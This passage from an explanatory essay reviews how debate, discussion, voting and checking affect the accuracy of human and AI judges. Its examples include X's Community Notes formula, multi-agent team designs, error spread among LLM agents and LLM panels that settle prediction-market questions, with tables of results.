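The paper's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Most of the AI judges were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. They had fewer mistakes to correct, and the debaters could tell them little new. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did benefit from debate when only the debaters could see the text under discussion.

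The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instruction also asked judges to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results partly measure how a model balances two conflicting requests.

The study provides little evidence about stronger judges, because all the AI judges were weaker than the debaters and several newer generations of models have appeared since Claude Opus 4.5. The two most recent judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, improved the most, which suggests that better models may be better judges, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

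### When judges discuss the case

People's accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and did not improve after they discussed it (62.2%). A vote weighted by confidence was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

Among AI judges, discussion mainly made the minority conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority conformed 53.8% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than wrong ones corrected theirs, though the difference was not significant when the analysis took confidence into account.

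Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges running on different models, but it did not help panels made up of copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, corrects errors in public. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

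The core of the rating formula, which Wojcik and colleagues published in 2022, predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The baseline μ (mu) is the same for all ratings, and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program works out these positions from who tends to agree with whom, without asking anyone about their politics. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's support that shared viewpoint does not explain, and the note has to score high enough on this term to appear.

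Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. One note has 100 ratings. All 90 raters on one side call it helpful and all ten on the other side call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.1. A second note, which 80% of each side finds helpful, has f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.4. The second note scores higher, although the first has 90% approval. (The real program also pulls all the values towards zero, which this example leaves out.)

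The formula partly substitutes for independent evidence, because people with opposing views are less likely to share a mistake. But since it measures only agreement, a false note can pass if both sides believe it, and a true one can fail if one side rejects it.

Published checks of the notes' accuracy are encouraging but narrow. In 2024, Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Delay is a larger problem. The same year, Chuai and colleagues found no clear evidence that introducing the notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes appeared too late to act in the early stage, when posts spread fastest. Both studies predate AI-written notes.

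Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer now produces 52% of the notes that X shows broadly. Among posts with such notes, 42% have only AI-written notes and 30% have only human-written ones. Volunteers are unpaid and gain little from correcting a stranger's post, and an AI writer removes most of the effort. People still have to rate its notes, so faster writing removes only part of the delay.

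Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, conclude that AI notes add to what people write. The figures do not quite prove this, because people might have written some of those notes if the AI had not written them first. Relying on one AI writer also risks monoculture, since raters can reject its bad notes but cannot rate notes it never proposed.

### Whether the formula is a hidden controller

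Users control which individual notes appear, since X's staff do not pick them. Miller and colleagues describe this as control by users rather than by the platform or an AI, but the company can change the formula, the threshold and the rules on who may rate. Each change could alter which notes appear even if every rating stayed the same.

The formula gives its owner much of the power to decide what others see, though it is not a central controller in the sense of setting what people write or how they rate. Readers cannot choose a different formula, although volunteers can stop taking part.

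Publishing the code and data limits that power, because outsiders can check whether X follows its own rule. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes running part of the official program on the entire history of ratings up to 5 May 2026 in less than 24 hours. Outsiders still cannot stop X from changing the rule.

### The case for a centre

A central checker can see everyone's work and send back what is wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the benefit. Suppose five agents each do one part of a job, each makes a mistake 10% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. Without checks, the job fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times as often as a single part. If a central checker catches three quarters of the mistakes, the job fails 12% of the time. In general, a job split among n unchecked agents fails at most n times as often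 as a single part.

Kim and colleagues reported a figure of 17.2 for independent agents. It exceeds this limit even for their largest teams, of nine members, because it measures extra work rather than failed tasks. The table compares it with other results from the same experiments.

| Design | Growth in error-related work | Contradictions | Missing context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
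| One agent | 1.0 | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 16.8% | 24.1% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised (debate) | 7.8 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 46.3% |

The centralised teams made the fewest reasoning errors but did not complete more tasks than the teams that debated. Both designs used nearly four times as much computation as a single agent. The better design depended on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent and debating teams did 75% better. On web research, debating teams did 9% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did almost no better. Checked work was clearly better than unchecked work, even without a central checker.

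A centre can also spread its own mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error that passes between LLM agents like an infection. If β is the rate at which an agent adopts a neighbour's error and δ the rate at which it drops one, an error grows at first when

β × ρ > δ

where ρ (rho) measures how densely the network connects its members. It is 2 for a ring and 4 for five agents who all talk to one another. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, an error would die out in the ring but spread in the group of five. In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached everyone when a hub relayed the messages and built up more slowly in decentralised groups. The central agent in the experiments by Choi and colleagues likewise made answers worse. Adding a centre therefore helps only if it catches more errors than it introduces.

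### Panels that pass hard questions to people

Prediction markets need somebody to decide what happened before they can pay the winners. The exchange Kalshi has staff for this. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. The outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a set time of between two hours and two days. A successful challenger receives part of the deposit, which rewards people for finding mistakes. Kota reports that people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. When someone does, holders of UMA's currency vote on the outcome, which takes two to four days, and those who vote wrongly lose money. Since the vote settles what counts as right, a voter may gain more by predicting the other votes than by checking the facts.

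Kota tested whether a panel of three language models could do this work on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known outcomes. All three models read the same search results. (The thesis names the models as GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but its results tables list GPT-4o in place of GPT-5 nano.) A vote weighted by confidence was right on 83.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 82.4%. If the models had erred independently, a plain majority vote would have been right on about 91%.

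A version in which the models discussed their answers was right on only 76.1% of questions. Kota argues that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers, but the thesis's counts do not support this. During the discussion, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two that cannot explain a gap of more than 80 questions. Its panels were already less accurate when they agreed before any discussion, so something else, perhaps the prompts, probably caused most of the difference.

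In the plain vote, the panel's agreement and average confidence predicted its accuracy well, which makes them useful for deciding which questions to pass to people.

| Panel's answer | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

Checking only the questions on which the models disagreed would have missed more than half of the panel's errors, because all three models gave the same wrong answer to 114 questions. In one case, the sources implied Medicaid cuts of about $825 billion, above the $800 billion that the contract required. All three models still answered no, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

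If human experts were right 95% of the time, passing them the 211 split questions would remove about 78 errors, or one for every 2.7 human decisions. Passing them the 415 questions answered unanimously but with lower confidence would remove about one error for every five decisions. Passing them the remaining 563 would add errors, because the experts would make about 28 mistakes where the panel made 12.

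No people took part in the test, so the 95% is an assumption. Questions that are hard for three models may be hard for experts too. Kota also chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions that were used to measure its success, so the cut-off may work less well on new questions. People would add most if they could look for more evidence. When the search results did not mention that the actor Glen Powell had hosted a television show, all three models wrongly answered that he had not, and a person reading only the same ten sources might have made the same mistake.

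### What the remedies cost

Passing questions to people is expensive, and several cheaper measures can prevent errors or make them easier to correct.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving dissent | almost nothing to record, some time to read | does not reveal unanimous errors |
| Judging before sharing | one early answer from each member | does not remove shared errors |
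| Hiding early counts | early members learn nothing from others | needs members with evidence of their own |
| Mixing models | weaker members may lower accuracy | models still share many errors |

Preserving dissent can be as simple as recording a vote as two to one instead of reporting only the winner. A user of Kota's panel can then see that the answer is little better than a coin toss. Not forcing agreement also helps, as the panels of Claude judges showed. Choi and colleagues tried an idealised rule under which an agent that had once given the right answer kept it, which raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds of debate from about 71% to 83%. The rule is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but the gain shows how much accuracy a group can lose when correct members give in. A usable version, in which agents kept answers that matched the majority, reached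 only 75%, slightly less than a plain vote.

AI agents can judge independently before sharing their answers with little extra work, since most debates already begin with separate answers. The group only has to save those answers and compare them with the final ones. For people, judging first takes extra work and some discipline.

In the seed example, if the counts are hidden from the first 15 people, each is right 67% of the time instead of up to 71%, which adds less than one wrong choice on average across all 15. Everyone who comes later can then follow a majority that is right 91% of the time. Hiding the counts for longer would improve the evidence further, but more people would have to choose without the help of the counts. Hiding counts is less useful where people have no evidence of their own, like the agents who chose songs by title.

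Mixing models has the least predictable effect on performance. The mixed panels of judges gained from discussion, but Kota's three different models together beat the best of them alone by only one point. Kim and colleagues put together 13 teams from different models. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, those with a central organiser did 12.6 percentage points worse on average, while those that debated did 2.0 points better.
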